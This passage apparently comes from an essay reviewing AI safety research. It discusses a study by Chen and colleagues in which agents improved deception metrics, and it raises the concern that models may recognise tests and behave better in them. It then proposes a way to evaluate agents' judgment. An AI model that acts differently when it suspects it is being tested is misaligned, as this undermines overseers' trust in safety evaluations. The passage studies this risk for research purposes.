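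The study doesn't settle the harder case, because people had decided beforehand what counts as deception and how to measure it. The agents only had to raise a score, not judge whether a good score means that a much more capable model would be safe in real use. Chen and colleagues say that their results may not apply to research that is hard to supervise, and that there is no benchmark to improve for unknown kinds of failure.

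Like the ten studies above, the ten improvements share an assumption. They are evidence of safety only if models behave in real use as they do in tests. If a model recognises tests and behaves better in them, all ten results could be misleading. Chen and colleagues addressed this to some extent in their experiments on larger models by rejecting methods that made a model more aware of being tested. Researchers could test whether agents notice when studies share a weak assumption by giving them many collections of studies, including studies that later proved wrong, and scoring their estimates of how likely each overall conclusion is to be true. The corrections would have to come after the agents' training data ended, and the agents would need to work without internet access.
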